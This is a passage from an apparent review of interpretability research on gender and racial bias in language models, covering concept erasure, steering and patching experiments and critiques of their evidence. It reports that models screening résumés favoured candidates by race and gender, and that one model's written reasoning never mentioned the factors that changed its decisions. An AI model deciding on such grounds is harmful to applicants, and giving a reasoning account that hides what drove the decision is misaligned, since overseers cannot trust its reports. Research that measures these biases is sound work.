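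Bolukbasi and colleagues applied this subtraction to static embeddings. They exempted words such as "mother" and "king", which ought to keep their gender. To identify these words, they used dictionary definitions to list 218 gender-specific words, then trained a classifier that extended the list to 6,449 of the embedding's 3 million words and phrases. They subtracted the gender component from all the others and rescaled the results to length 1. They also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" to differ only in gender, so that "babysit" would be equally close to both.

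Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 "she is to he" analogies stereotypical before the edit and 6% after it. The original embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the edited one with "physician". Scores on three standard tests of word similarity and analogies changed by at most 0.4 points.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the gender information remained after the edit. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words, judged by their original positions on the gender direction, and used an algorithm to cluster the edited vectors into two groups. The groups matched the original gender of 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 edited vectors predicted the original gender of 4,000 other words with 88.9% accuracy.

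The edit barely changes the distances between neutral words, because the average occupation had a cosine of only 0.08 with the gender direction. Removing that component changes the dot product of two typical occupations by about 0.006. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but does not determine it. A résumé classifier trained on biased decisions could still learn to prefer one cluster of words to the other.

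Some of this clustering probably has little to do with stereotypes. The most male words included "rookie" and "training camp", and the most female included "bra" and "breastfeeding". Sports words would lie near one another even if nobody associated sport with men. A classifier can still use topics as a stand-in for gender, so the finding matters to a developer who wants to hide gender. But the 92.5% figure doesn't measure how much stereotyping remains.

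### Hiding a group from every linear probe

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The method trains a linear probe to predict the group, projects out the direction the probe uses, and repeats with a new probe until no linear probe can recover the group. One round is often not enough. Suppose women's and men's average activations differ by (3, 4), but the probe uses only the second number because the first is noisier. Removing the second number leaves a difference of 3 in the first, which the next probe can use.

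Projecting out the difference between the two groups' average embeddings removes all the group information a linear probe could use in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared this "mean projection" with 35 rounds of INLP. Mean projection was about as good at preventing linear probes from detecting gender, and it changed the nearest neighbours of random words less, but INLP led to better scores on the WEAT association test.

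In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues proved that if two groups have the same average vector, no linear classifier can tell them apart with a lower average loss than a constant guess. If the averages differ, some linear classifier can. Both results hold for convex loss functions, including the usual one for training classifiers.

The first half of the proof uses the fact that the average of a linear score w · x + b over a group equals the score of the group's average vector. Because the loss is convex, the average loss in the group is at least as large as the loss at that average score. If both groups have the same average vector, they have the same average score, so a classifier that gives everyone this score does at least as well as the original.

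Many edits can equalise the averages. LEACE uses the one that moves the vectors least, measured by mean squared distance. For two groups, the formula reduces to

x′ = x − [ Δᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ) / Δᵀ C⁻¹ Δ ] Δ,

where Δ is the difference between the group averages, μ is the overall average and C is the covariance matrix of the vectors. The fraction estimates how far x has shifted towards one of the groups, and the edit undoes that shift.

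The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and only the data from which the developer computed the averages. Suppose half the women have the value −1 on some axis and half have 1, while all the men have 0. Both groups average 0, so the best-fitting logistic regression makes the same prediction for everyone, but squaring the value separates the groups perfectly. The later layers of a transformer are nonlinear and could use the information that remains. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless the developer knows in detail how the data were generated.

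### Equal averages, unequal treatment

Even a linear classifier can treat two groups differently after a perfect linear erasure. Belrose and colleagues used a classifier to predict people's occupations from BERT's vectors for their online biographies. They measured the gap between women and men in the share of people whose occupation the classifier predicted correctly. When they erased gender from the vectors, this gap fell across occupations from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they refitted the classifier to the edited vectors, the gap rose to 0.158.

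He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, explain how this can happen. Equal averages for women and men overall don't imply equal averages within each occupation. In an invented dataset, 80% of the women are nurses and 20% are engineers, while for men the shares are reversed. Each vector has two numbers, one for occupation (1 for nurses, 0 for engineers) and one for gender (0.5 for women, −0.5 for men). The averages are (0.8, 0.5) for women and (0.2, −0.5) for men, so Δ is (0.6, 1). LEACE sets the gender number to 0 and subtracts 0.6 times its old value from the occupation number:

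| | Occupation number before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Women nurses | 1 | 0.7 |
| Men nurses | 1 | 1.3 |
| Women engineers | 0 | −0.3 |
| Men engineers | 0 | 0.3 |

Women and men now both average 0.5, but in each occupation the women are 0.6 below the men. The original occupation number had no such gap.

He and colleagues prove that the conflict is general. Suppose an edit makes the group averages equal within each occupation. The overall averages then still differ by

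β (average nurse − average engineer),

where β is the share of women who are nurses minus the share of men who are, here 0.6. Removing this difference as well means removing the linear difference between nurses and engineers, which the classifier needs.

They tested LEACE on 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs and on chest X-rays. With every image model they tried on the photographs, the erased attribute could still be detected among pictures with the same task label. They recommend equalising the averages within each label instead, which on the X-rays recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE. Similarly, an employer who wants to treat equally qualified applicants equally needs the averages to match among those applicants, and an overall erasure doesn't ensure that.

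### Probe accuracy and the damage from erasure

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used erasure to test which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. They removed each property from the final layer with INLP and counted how often BERT still predicted the right word. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. With nothing removed, BERT was right about 94% of the time.

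| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the commonest label | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
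| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the damage from erasure (p = 0.871). In the clearest case, a probe could recover phrase boundaries fairly well, but erasing them did not make BERT less accurate at predicting words. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used this information.

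Raw probe accuracy is a poor measure here because some properties are much easier to guess than others. Ranking the six properties by how far the probe beats guessing gives a rank correlation of 0.77 with the damage. However, six properties is a small sample, and the damage also tended to grow with the number of directions removed. There is strong evidence that a model need not use what a probe can find, but weaker evidence that probe results are unrelated to use.

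INLP can also remove far more dimensions than necessary. For grammatical relations, it removed all but 30 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing as many at random was nearly as harmful. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the test for parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360. INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so the conclusion about where BERT uses parts of speech depended on the method. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that random removal hurt the model more than INLP did in two of three cases, which did not happen with mean projection or LEACE.

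Erasing a concept can also damage unrelated information, which can make the concept look more important than it is. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, but to 3.24 with an older method that ignores correlations between dimensions. Removing random directions left the error at 0.69. LLaMA seems to rely on part-of-speech information, but the older method alone would have exaggerated how much.

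*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) scores an edit on completeness (whether the target property changes as intended) and selectivity (whether other properties stay the same). It combines the two with a harmonic mean, so an edit with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 scores only 0.45.

### Race and gender in hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used erasure on models that screen job applicants. They gave each of 111 real information technology résumés names and pronouns suggesting a Black or White, female or male candidate, and asked the models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, and they averaged the results across these instructions.

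With simple prompts, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. These changes produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points. With Mistral Small 24B, for instance, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points when the prompt included details about Meta.

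The gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men in all the models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet reached different decisions on 63 résumés depending on the candidate's apparent race or gender, but it never mentioned these as a factor in its reasoning.

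Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four open models. They found the race and gender directions from a synthetic dataset of short decision scenarios, not from the résumés. The edit has four steps:

1. At each layer, average the activations over all the tokens in the texts about each group. Call the two averages r₁ and r₂.
2. Subtract r₂ from r₁, divide each number in the result by its standard deviation across activations, and scale the vector to length 1. This gives the direction u.
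3. Find the midpoint between the groups along this direction, b = ½ (r₁ · u + r₂ · u).
4. While the model processes a résumé, move every activation v to the midpoint, so that v′ = v − (v · u − b) u.

The model repeats the last step at every token and layer, with one correction for race and another for gender.

Moving activations to the midpoint changes them less than projecting the direction out. In the earlier example, Emma's activation has a projection of 5 onto d. Suppose Jack's is (2.6, 1.8), which has a projection of 3. Projecting out d moves Emma's activation by 5 and Jack's by 3, but moving both to the midpoint of 4 shifts each by only 1. Both edits make the two activations identical. In early tests, the Gemma-3 models could not give valid answers after the direction was projected out, but they still worked after the midpoint edit.

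After the edit, the gaps were typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The directions therefore transferred from short synthetic scenarios to long, real résumés with unfamiliar company details. This is good evidence that these models represent race and gender similarly across different prompts.

The edit also worked when the résumés contained no names. Karvonen and Marks added a line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. They used Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, to signal Black candidates, and Georgetown and Emory to signal White ones. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the edit removed most of the difference. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college also signals prestige and region. But they derived the race direction from unrelated texts, so the edit's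 success suggests that the models were inferring race from the college.

The unwanted effects of erasure varied between models. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the interview rates are averages over all candidates in the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
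| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias. That can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. Its race and gender gaps were at most 12 points each, so closing both by raising the lower rates would add at most about 12 points to the average. The edit seems to have raised this model's interview rate for every group. In the simple setting, where there was little bias to correct, no model's rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

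### Does a closed gap reveal a stereotype?

The experiment is strong evidence that the models' decisions depended on recognising the candidate's group, because the models treated the groups nearly alike once the edit made them harder to tell apart. It does not show that the direction contained a stereotype, such as a belief that one group is more skilled. Deleting the names from paper applications would also stop a prejudiced recruiter from acting on them, even though the prejudice is the recruiter's.

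The race direction might overlap with a direction for competence, or it might encode only race, with later layers using it differently depending on the rest of the prompt. The edit would close the gap in either case.

The experiment's details fit better with a response that depends on the prompt. The names could presumably signal race just as well in the simple prompts, but the gaps were close to zero there and grew when the company details appeared. The gaps also favoured Black candidates, whereas Caliskan and colleagues had found European American names closer to pleasant words in a word embedding, though this contrast is only suggestive because that embedding is a very different model. Karvonen and Marks say that general associations, such as the one between "nurse" and caregiving, may survive their edit.

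The models may also have kept some information about race even though the gap closed. Dividing by the standard deviations in the second step usually tilts u away from the difference between the group averages, so the averages can still differ after the edit. If they do, LEACE's theorem implies that a linear probe could use the difference to help predict race.

### A race subspace that transferred poorly

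Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success with two smaller models, Gemma 2B Instruct and LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct. They invented university and job applications with names suggesting that the applicant was Asian, Black, Latino or White. Gemma admitted 62% of applicants with White names and about 50% of those with Black names, so its bias was the opposite of the one Karvonen and Marks found.

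They looked for a subspace, a set of directions that together encode race, rather than a single direction. They trained it so that copying one applicant's component in that subspace into another applicant's run would have the same effect on the decision as swapping the names. In Gemma, the subspace had 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions, and copying the component reproduced the effect of swapping the names in up to 85% of test cases.

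Their bias score, which runs from 0 to 50, measures how much the decision varies when the same qualifications appear with names from all four groups. Replacing each applicant's component in the subspace with the average over all applicants lowered Gemma's score by 57% for university admissions, from 13.5 to 5.8, and by 38% for hiring, from 8.6 to 5.3. Averaging reduced LLaMA's bias in admissions by 32%, but the team could not reduce it in hiring.

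Projecting out the whole subspace worked even better for admissions, where the bias score fell to 2.6. In hiring, the same edit made Gemma reject every applicant, as did projecting out 500 random dimensions. The bias score was then 0 only because nobody got an offer, but a study that reported the score alone would have counted this as a perfect result.

The admissions subspace also reduced hiring bias by 63%, but it failed when Nguyen and Tan changed the format of the admissions prompt. When the qualifications appeared as a bulleted list, averaging within the subspace cut the acceptance rate from about 41% to 4%. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging within the subspace reduced the bias score from 22.3 to 4.8. Averaging the entire activation reduced it to 5.1, so the subspace had little to do with the improvement.

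Nguyen and Tan's results may differ from Karvonen and Marks's partly because of how they found and applied their subspace. They trained it to reproduce changes in the answer and applied it at the last token of the prompt, where the activation already contains much of the information about whether the model will answer "Yes" or "No". The subspace may therefore have included part of the decision as well as race. Karvonen and Marks derived their directions from differences between texts about the two groups, without using the answers, and edited every token and layer. Their models were also much larger, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

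### Reducing stereotyped answers by fine-tuning

Developers can also try to reduce bias by changing a model's weights instead of its activations. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, fine-tuned three language models on questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. The training lowered the probability of the stereotypical answer, raised the probability of the other, and penalised any difference between the two probabilities. A further penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour on neutral questions.

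Arzaghi and colleagues call the difference between the two probabilities intrinsic bias, although it is a property of the output, not of the geometry. In Llama 3.1 8B, the difference fell from 0.56 to 0.06. Without the penalty on the difference, Gemma 2 2B put all the probability on the anti-stereotypical answer, which replaced one bias with its opposite.

They then used the models to predict income, employment and credit risk from written descriptions of people. In one test, they kept the language model frozen and trained a logistic regression on its embeddings. Most of the gaps between women and men were smaller than with the original models. For example, with Llama the difference in how often the classifier predicted employment for women and men fell from 0.084 to 0.071. The classifier's only input was the embeddings, so fine-tuning must have changed them in a way that affected its predictions.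 But fine-tuning alters many directions at once, so this result doesn't show that a gender direction was responsible.

In another test, Arzaghi and colleagues trained the language models themselves on each prediction task. Fairness improved in 23 of 27 comparisons across three models, three datasets and three measures of fairness, though many of the improvements were small. Llama's intrinsic bias had fallen by about 90%, but the difference in how often it predicted a high income for women and men fell only from 0.308 to 0.303. On the credit data, the corresponding difference rose from 0.050 to 0.118. They say that their experiments do not establish a direct or monotonic relationship between intrinsic bias and fairness in later decisions.

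## Steering and patching experiments: changing a representation and watching the output

Erasure shows what a model does without a piece of information. Steering and patching experiments put information in. In steering, an activation h becomes

h′ = h + αv,

where v is the added vector and α is the strength. Researchers often use the difference between two groups' average activations as v, so a strength of 1 moves an activation by the average difference between the groups. A patch comes from another input, so it usually has a size that the model itself produces, but in steering the experimenter chooses the size. Some of the recent evidence for hidden racial bias comes from steering at strengths of up to 40.

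### Direct and indirect effects

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used patching to trace gender bias through GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Mediation analysis splits a cause's effect according to the route it takes. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, the patients take aspirin, and the aspirin affects their disease. The drug has an indirect effect through the aspirin and a direct effect through everything else. In a language model, the input corresponds to the drug, the output to the patient's health, and a neuron or attention head to the aspirin.

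For the prompt "The nurse said that", Vig and colleagues divided the probability of "he" as the next word by the probability of "she". GPT-2 gave "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so this ratio, y, was 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, and y rose to 13.1. The total effect is the relative change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. For a component z of the network, the other two effects are

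direct effect = y(text says "man", z as for "nurse") / y("nurse") − 1

indirect effect = y(text says "nurse", z as for "man") / y("nurse") − 1.

A patching experiment measures the indirect effect by setting one component to the value it would have for "man" while leaving the text unchanged.

To study attention heads, researchers used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which could continue with "was caring" or "was screaming". They then replaced the heads' attention weights with those from the same sentence with "he" instead of "she". In the small version of GPT-2, patching 10 of the 144 heads had as large an effect as patching all of them. For the sentences about occupations, the neurons with the largest indirect effects were mostly in the word embeddings and the first layer. The total effect was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects,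 although this isn't guaranteed in a nonlinear network.

Replacing "nurse" with "man" makes the person male by definition, so "he" is the correct pronoun. A neuron with a large indirect effect therefore helps carry gender information from a noun to a pronoun, but it may not be involved in the link between nurses and women. Patching from a sentence about an engineer would test the stereotype more directly.

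### Enlarging a patch

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, show how much the size of a patch can matter. They asked OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open language model, for short descriptions of patients with particular diseases. In its descriptions, 94% of patients with multiple sclerosis were women, compared with about 76% in US studies. They then took the output of one feed-forward layer for the word "Male" in "The patient is Male" and inserted it at the last token of the disease's name.

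The patch did not change the patient's gender at its natural size, but at twice that size or more, it made every patient a man. The text stayed about as fluent as before, and the patient's medical history hardly changed in the published example.

A patch taken from the words "prostate cancer" worked the same way. At five times its natural size, it also switched the pronoun in 25 of 26 sentences about people in stereotypically female occupations, so OLMo seems to represent gender similarly in medical and ordinary text. The representation of race was harder to change. Even enlarged patches in a single layer had a limited effect, and patching several neighbouring layers together worked better, which suggests that information about race is spread across more layers.

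Neither the failure at natural size nor the success at double size shows whether OLMo ordinarily uses this layer to determine a patient's gender. The patch changed only one layer at one token, so at natural size other parts of the network could still have made a female patient more likely in the output.

In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) enlarged activations much further. They gave three models sentences from clinical notes in which only a language or country suggested the patient's race, and asked whether the patient was White, Black or Asian. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 White patients Asian. To find neurons that might be responsible, the researchers trained probes for race and searched the last four layers for neurons whose output vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's weights. Some promoted explicit labels such as "Asian", while others promoted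 related words such as "Vietnam" or "Moscow".

They then multiplied the neurons' activations by 5, 10 or 20 and made them all negative, so that each neuron worked against the words it normally promotes. A factor of 5 on the explicit-label neurons corrected the answers for all the mislabelled patients in Qwen2.5-7B, 75% in Mistral-7B and about 80% in Llama. The Qwen and Mistral figures are rough because those models had made their most common error for only 27 and 16 patients. At a factor of 20, Qwen gave no usable answer in 63% of cases.

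Neurons for indirect cues had less effect than those for explicit labels, even though in Llama the ones for Asian cues were more active on average. How strongly a neuron activates is therefore a poor guide to its causal influence.

The corrections don't show that the edit made the model more accurate. Changing neurons so close to the output can make the word "Asian" less likely whatever the note contains, and a model that can no longer answer "Asian" will stop mislabelling White patients as Asian. Applying the same edit to notes about Asian patients would show whether accuracy had improved. The prompt asked for the patient's race, so the experiment also doesn't show that these neurons affect medical decisions.

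### An "expertise" direction

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for a representation of competence that might link a person's group to a hiring decision. They averaged a model's activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic." An activation's projection onto the resulting vector is its expertise score.

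As a check, they asked the models work questions from 20 occupations and included the user's job in the prompt. The score was higher for nearly all occupations when the job matched the question. Adding the vector to the activations made the answers harder to read and subtracting it made them easier, according to formulas that count long sentences, long words and unfamiliar words.

They also steered the models on 111 CVs for an information technology job. Each model had to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether to hire the candidate.

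| Model | Hired with vector subtracted | Hired without steering | Hired with vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

The steering strength was 5 in either direction, except for a strength of −10 in Gemma-2-9B. The vector clearly has a strong effect on the output, but it may not be specific to expertise. It had high cosine similarity with vectors for several other desirable traits, and in Llama, subtracting a "collaboration" vector also lowered the hiring rate, from 95.3% to 85.4%. Steering with a random vector of the same length would show how much of the effect any change of that size produces.

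Llama also shows that steering with a vector can strongly affect a model's decisions even when that vector doesn't explain the decisions it makes without steering. Subtracting the expertise vector more than halved Llama's hiring rate, yet the candidates it rejected without steering had slightly higher expertise scores than those it hired (0.17 against 0.16). A low position along this direction therefore doesn't explain those rejections. In the Gemma models, hired candidates scored higher than rejected ones, but by less than 1%.

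Fuentes and Mueller conclude that gender, race and socioeconomic status shift the expertise score even where the output shows no difference, but the evidence for gender and race is weak. For the work questions, they write in the main text that the score responds to both, but they report no significant differences for either in a figure caption. For hiring, they write that the internal signals differ between groups, but they report in an appendix that neither the scores nor the hiring rates differ significantly by race or gender. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the average scores of the four groups ranged from 34.91 to 35.07.

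Socioeconomic status did affect the models, but it also affected the reading level of their answers, so testing the output could have revealed that bias. The steering results therefore show that a large change in represented expertise can alter hiring, but they don't show that race or gender causes such a change.

### Equal approval rates and a growing internal difference

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) make the strongest claim for a hidden bias that could affect decisions. They wrote 1,500 matched pairs of mortgage applications, identical except that one name was associated with White Americans and the other with Black Americans. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-3-12B approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Its decisions differed in 22 pairs, favouring the White name in 12 and the Black name in 10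 (p = 0.83). The standard formula for paired data gives a 95% interval for the gap of about −0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, so any bias in the model's decisions in this setting is probably small.

The activations did differ. At each layer, Tripathy and Buckmann took the activation at the last token of every application, computed the difference within each pair, and averaged these differences across pairs. The length of the average difference grew from about 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. They describe this as a racial signal that the model amplifies, learns to ignore, and finally flattens as a "fail-safe".

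Much of this pattern may come from changes in the scale of the activations. The difference was about 1% of the size of a typical activation both at layer 24, where it began to grow, and at layer 46, near its peak, so it grew roughly in step with the activations. The fall at the end may come from the rescaling that a transformer applies before it computes its output. The average cosine similarity between paired applications, which ignores scale, dipped slightly in the last layer, so the two versions were if anything less alike there.

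An experiment on 100 pairs of applications used the difference as a steering vector to test whether it could affect decisions. Before steering, Gemma approved 32 of the applications with White names and 31 of those with Black names. Adding 40 times the difference in layers 18 to 24 turned almost all of the 32 White-name approvals into denials. Steering in the opposite direction, or starting from denials, had little effect.

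In Qwen2.5-14B, the asymmetry was reversed. Steering was most effective on applications with Black names, and it worked in later layers. Steering did not reliably reverse Llama-3.1-8B's answers, because in the layers where it had an effect, the two permitted answers together had a probability below 0.5. Tripathy and Buckmann used a sparse autoencoder on Gemma and found no features that corresponded to race. They suggest that the information is spread over many features, or that the autoencoder had too few to isolate it.

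They also found that changing the model's instructions or retraining a tiny part of it could produce large racial gaps in approvals, but these changes can create a bias as well as expose an existing one.

### Is the effect really one-sided?

Tripathy and Buckmann expected equal reversal rates within each of two pairs of conditions if the model treated the groups symmetrically. In one pair, they pushed White-name approvals towards the Black-name average and Black-name approvals towards the White-name average. But if moving towards the Black-name average steadily lowers the model's preference for approval, and moving the other way steadily raises it, the Black-name approvals should become more secure rather than turn into denials.

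| Starting decision | Push towards | Expected from a steady effect | Observed in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| White name, approved | Black names | Denials | Almost all reversed |
| Black name, approved | White names | No reversals | Few |
| White name, denied | Black names | No reversals | Few |
| Black name, denied | White names | Approvals, if close to the threshold | Few |

Only the last row might be surprising, and whether it is depends on how far the denied applications were from the threshold. Suppose a push at full strength changes the gap between the model's scores ("approve" minus "deny") by 4 points. An approved application with a gap of 3 would end at −1 and become a denial, but a denied one with a gap of −6 would end at −2 and stay a denial, even though the push changed both gaps equally. Gemma denied nearly three quarters of the applications, including many with very poor credit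 scores, so this could well explain the result. Comparing the average change in the gap, instead of the number of reversals, would show whether it does.

### A push forty times the natural difference

If the average difference is 1% as long as an activation, a strength of 40 adds a vector 40% as long as the activation. If that vector is at right angles to the activation, it turns the activation by about 22 degrees. Swapping a name turns the activation so little that the cosine between the original and the new activation stays close to 1. The experiment used strengths of 0, 5, 10 and upwards, so none matched the natural difference, which is a strength of 1.

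The reversals could then come from steering magnifying a tiny effect rather than from suppressed bias. Suppose an approved application leads by 2 points and a strength of 40 is just enough to remove that lead. If the effect is proportional to strength, the natural difference lowers the lead by 2/40 = 0.05 points. That would change the decision only for applications almost exactly on the threshold, and an audit of 1,500 pairs could easily miss it.

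Alternatively, the intervention may create a state that the model never reaches on natural inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common interventions, including adding a difference between group averages, move activations outside their natural distribution. They call this harmless when the change has no effect on later layers, and "pernicious" when it activates a pathway that natural inputs never activate.

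Their worked example is a small network that puts inputs into class A if the sum of its hidden units is above zero, and otherwise into class B. One of the hidden units computes

max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄).

The natural inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The unit gives 0 for all four. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit now gives 0.5 and the other units give 0, so the network classifies the new input as A. The steering vector produces the intended answer through a unit that does not affect the network's output on the natural inputs.

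The strength in this example is only 1, so a small multiplier doesn't guarantee a natural state. Steering in a straight line can also move activations outside their natural distribution when natural activations lie on a curve. Grant and colleagues stress that whether this matters depends on the claim. Someone who wants to know whether steering can make a model discriminate may not care which pathway it uses, but the pathway is crucial to the claim that the model already has a bias it suppresses.

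### How often do interventions use the wrong pathway?

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested the objection by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test sentences but could change the answer if an intervention activated them. Switching them off afterwards showed which interventions had depended on them. The tasks were simple, such as choosing "he" or "she" after "The king from Paris said that".

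Distance from the natural activations was a poor way to detect successes that used a planted pathway. On the gender task, two common distance measures detected them with an AUC between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance, so these successes tended to lie closer to the natural activations than the genuine ones did. Directions that the researchers had optimised to change the answer were especially likely to use the planted pathways. For the three kinds of pathway that drove single neurons outside their natural range, 81% to 100% of these directions' successes on the gender task depended on the planted pathway.

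As a better check, Liu and Chen repeated each intervention while keeping every neuron in the later layers within the range it shows when the model naturally gives the same answer. If the effect disappeared, it had depended on unnatural activity. In the original models, with nothing planted, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions failed this check. The standard interventions included adding group differences at strengths of up to 5.

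This is fairly reassuring about moderate steering, but it doesn't show that the mortgage experiment is sound, because that experiment needed much stronger steering in a different model and on a more complex task. The check also caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which each neuron stayed within its natural range and only the combination was unusual, compared with 80% to 94% of those in which single neurons left their range. Applying it to Gemma would still be informative, because if the denials disappeared when the neurons after layer 24 stayed within the range they show in ordinary denials, the reversals would be poor evidence of a bias in how the model normally works.

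### Placebos and vectors of unequal length

To check whether any difference between names would have the same effect, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the procedure with pairs in which both names were associated with White Americans, or both with Black Americans. The average differences were much smaller and reversed far fewer decisions. This is good evidence that Gemma encodes something that separates the two racial groups, beyond differences between individual names.

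The placebo is a weaker control for steering. Differences between randomly chosen names from one group tend to cancel out when averaged, which makes the placebo vector short. The steering formula multiplies the raw vector by the strength, so at strength 40 a short vector changes the representation less than a long one does. A fair comparison would scale the placebo vectors to the length of the racial vector.

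Pushing Black-name approvals towards the White-name average reversed few decisions, even though the vector was exactly as long as the one that caused the denials. This is the best evidence against general damage, because it shows that Gemma doesn't deny an application whenever its activations are disturbed that much. The direction of the push matters, but with 15 names in each group, it may reflect how common the names are or what social class they suggest, as well as race.

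Unequal vector lengths also complicate the test of whether the late-layer difference is still relevant to decisions. Steering in the late layers had little effect, so Tripathy and Buckmann took the vector from layer 46 and added it at layer 24. It reversed all 32 approvals at a strength of 10, while layer 24's own vector needed a much greater strength. They infer that the model had amplified the racial signal, not just accumulated noise. But they compared the vectors at equal strength, and the late one is much longer. If it were ten times as long, a strength of 10 would add as much as a strength of 100 with layer 24's own vector. Scaling both vectors to the same length would show whether the late one's direction has a greater effect or the vector is only longer.

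### What patching at natural size would add

A natural-size experiment would patch only the racial direction between the two applications in a pair. The researchers could then measure the change in the gap between "approve" and "deny", which can reveal effects too small to reverse a decision. Such a test can give a positive result, as Robbani's did for race and ideology with natural-size patches between survey identities.

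Mediation analysis would also give "suppressed bias" a precise meaning. Suppose that changing a White name to a Black one lowers the gap by 0.5 points through the racial direction and raises it by 0.5 points through the rest of the network. The total effect is 0, so an audit of the output finds nothing, even though the model contains a bias and something that cancels it. The audit would give the same result for a model in which both effects are 0 and there is no bias to suppress. Steering at a strength of 40 could reverse decisions in either model, so a reversal would not distinguish them.

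If later layers cancel the signal, they will also cancel a patch at layer 24, and the output won't change. To separate the two effects, the experimenters would need to hold those layers' responses at their original values while changing the racial direction. If the gap then moved consistently against applicants with Black names, that would be direct evidence that Gemma suppresses a bias when it handles ordinary applications.

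## Experiments on whether distances and angles predict changes in output

Steering and erasure move activations along one or a few chosen directions. A broader claim is that the whole arrangement of activations matters, so inputs with nearby activations lead to similar outputs, and directions at a small angle to each other have similar effects. The most direct evidence for this claim concerns weekdays, months, letters and ages, not social groups.

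### Writing a new day onto the circle

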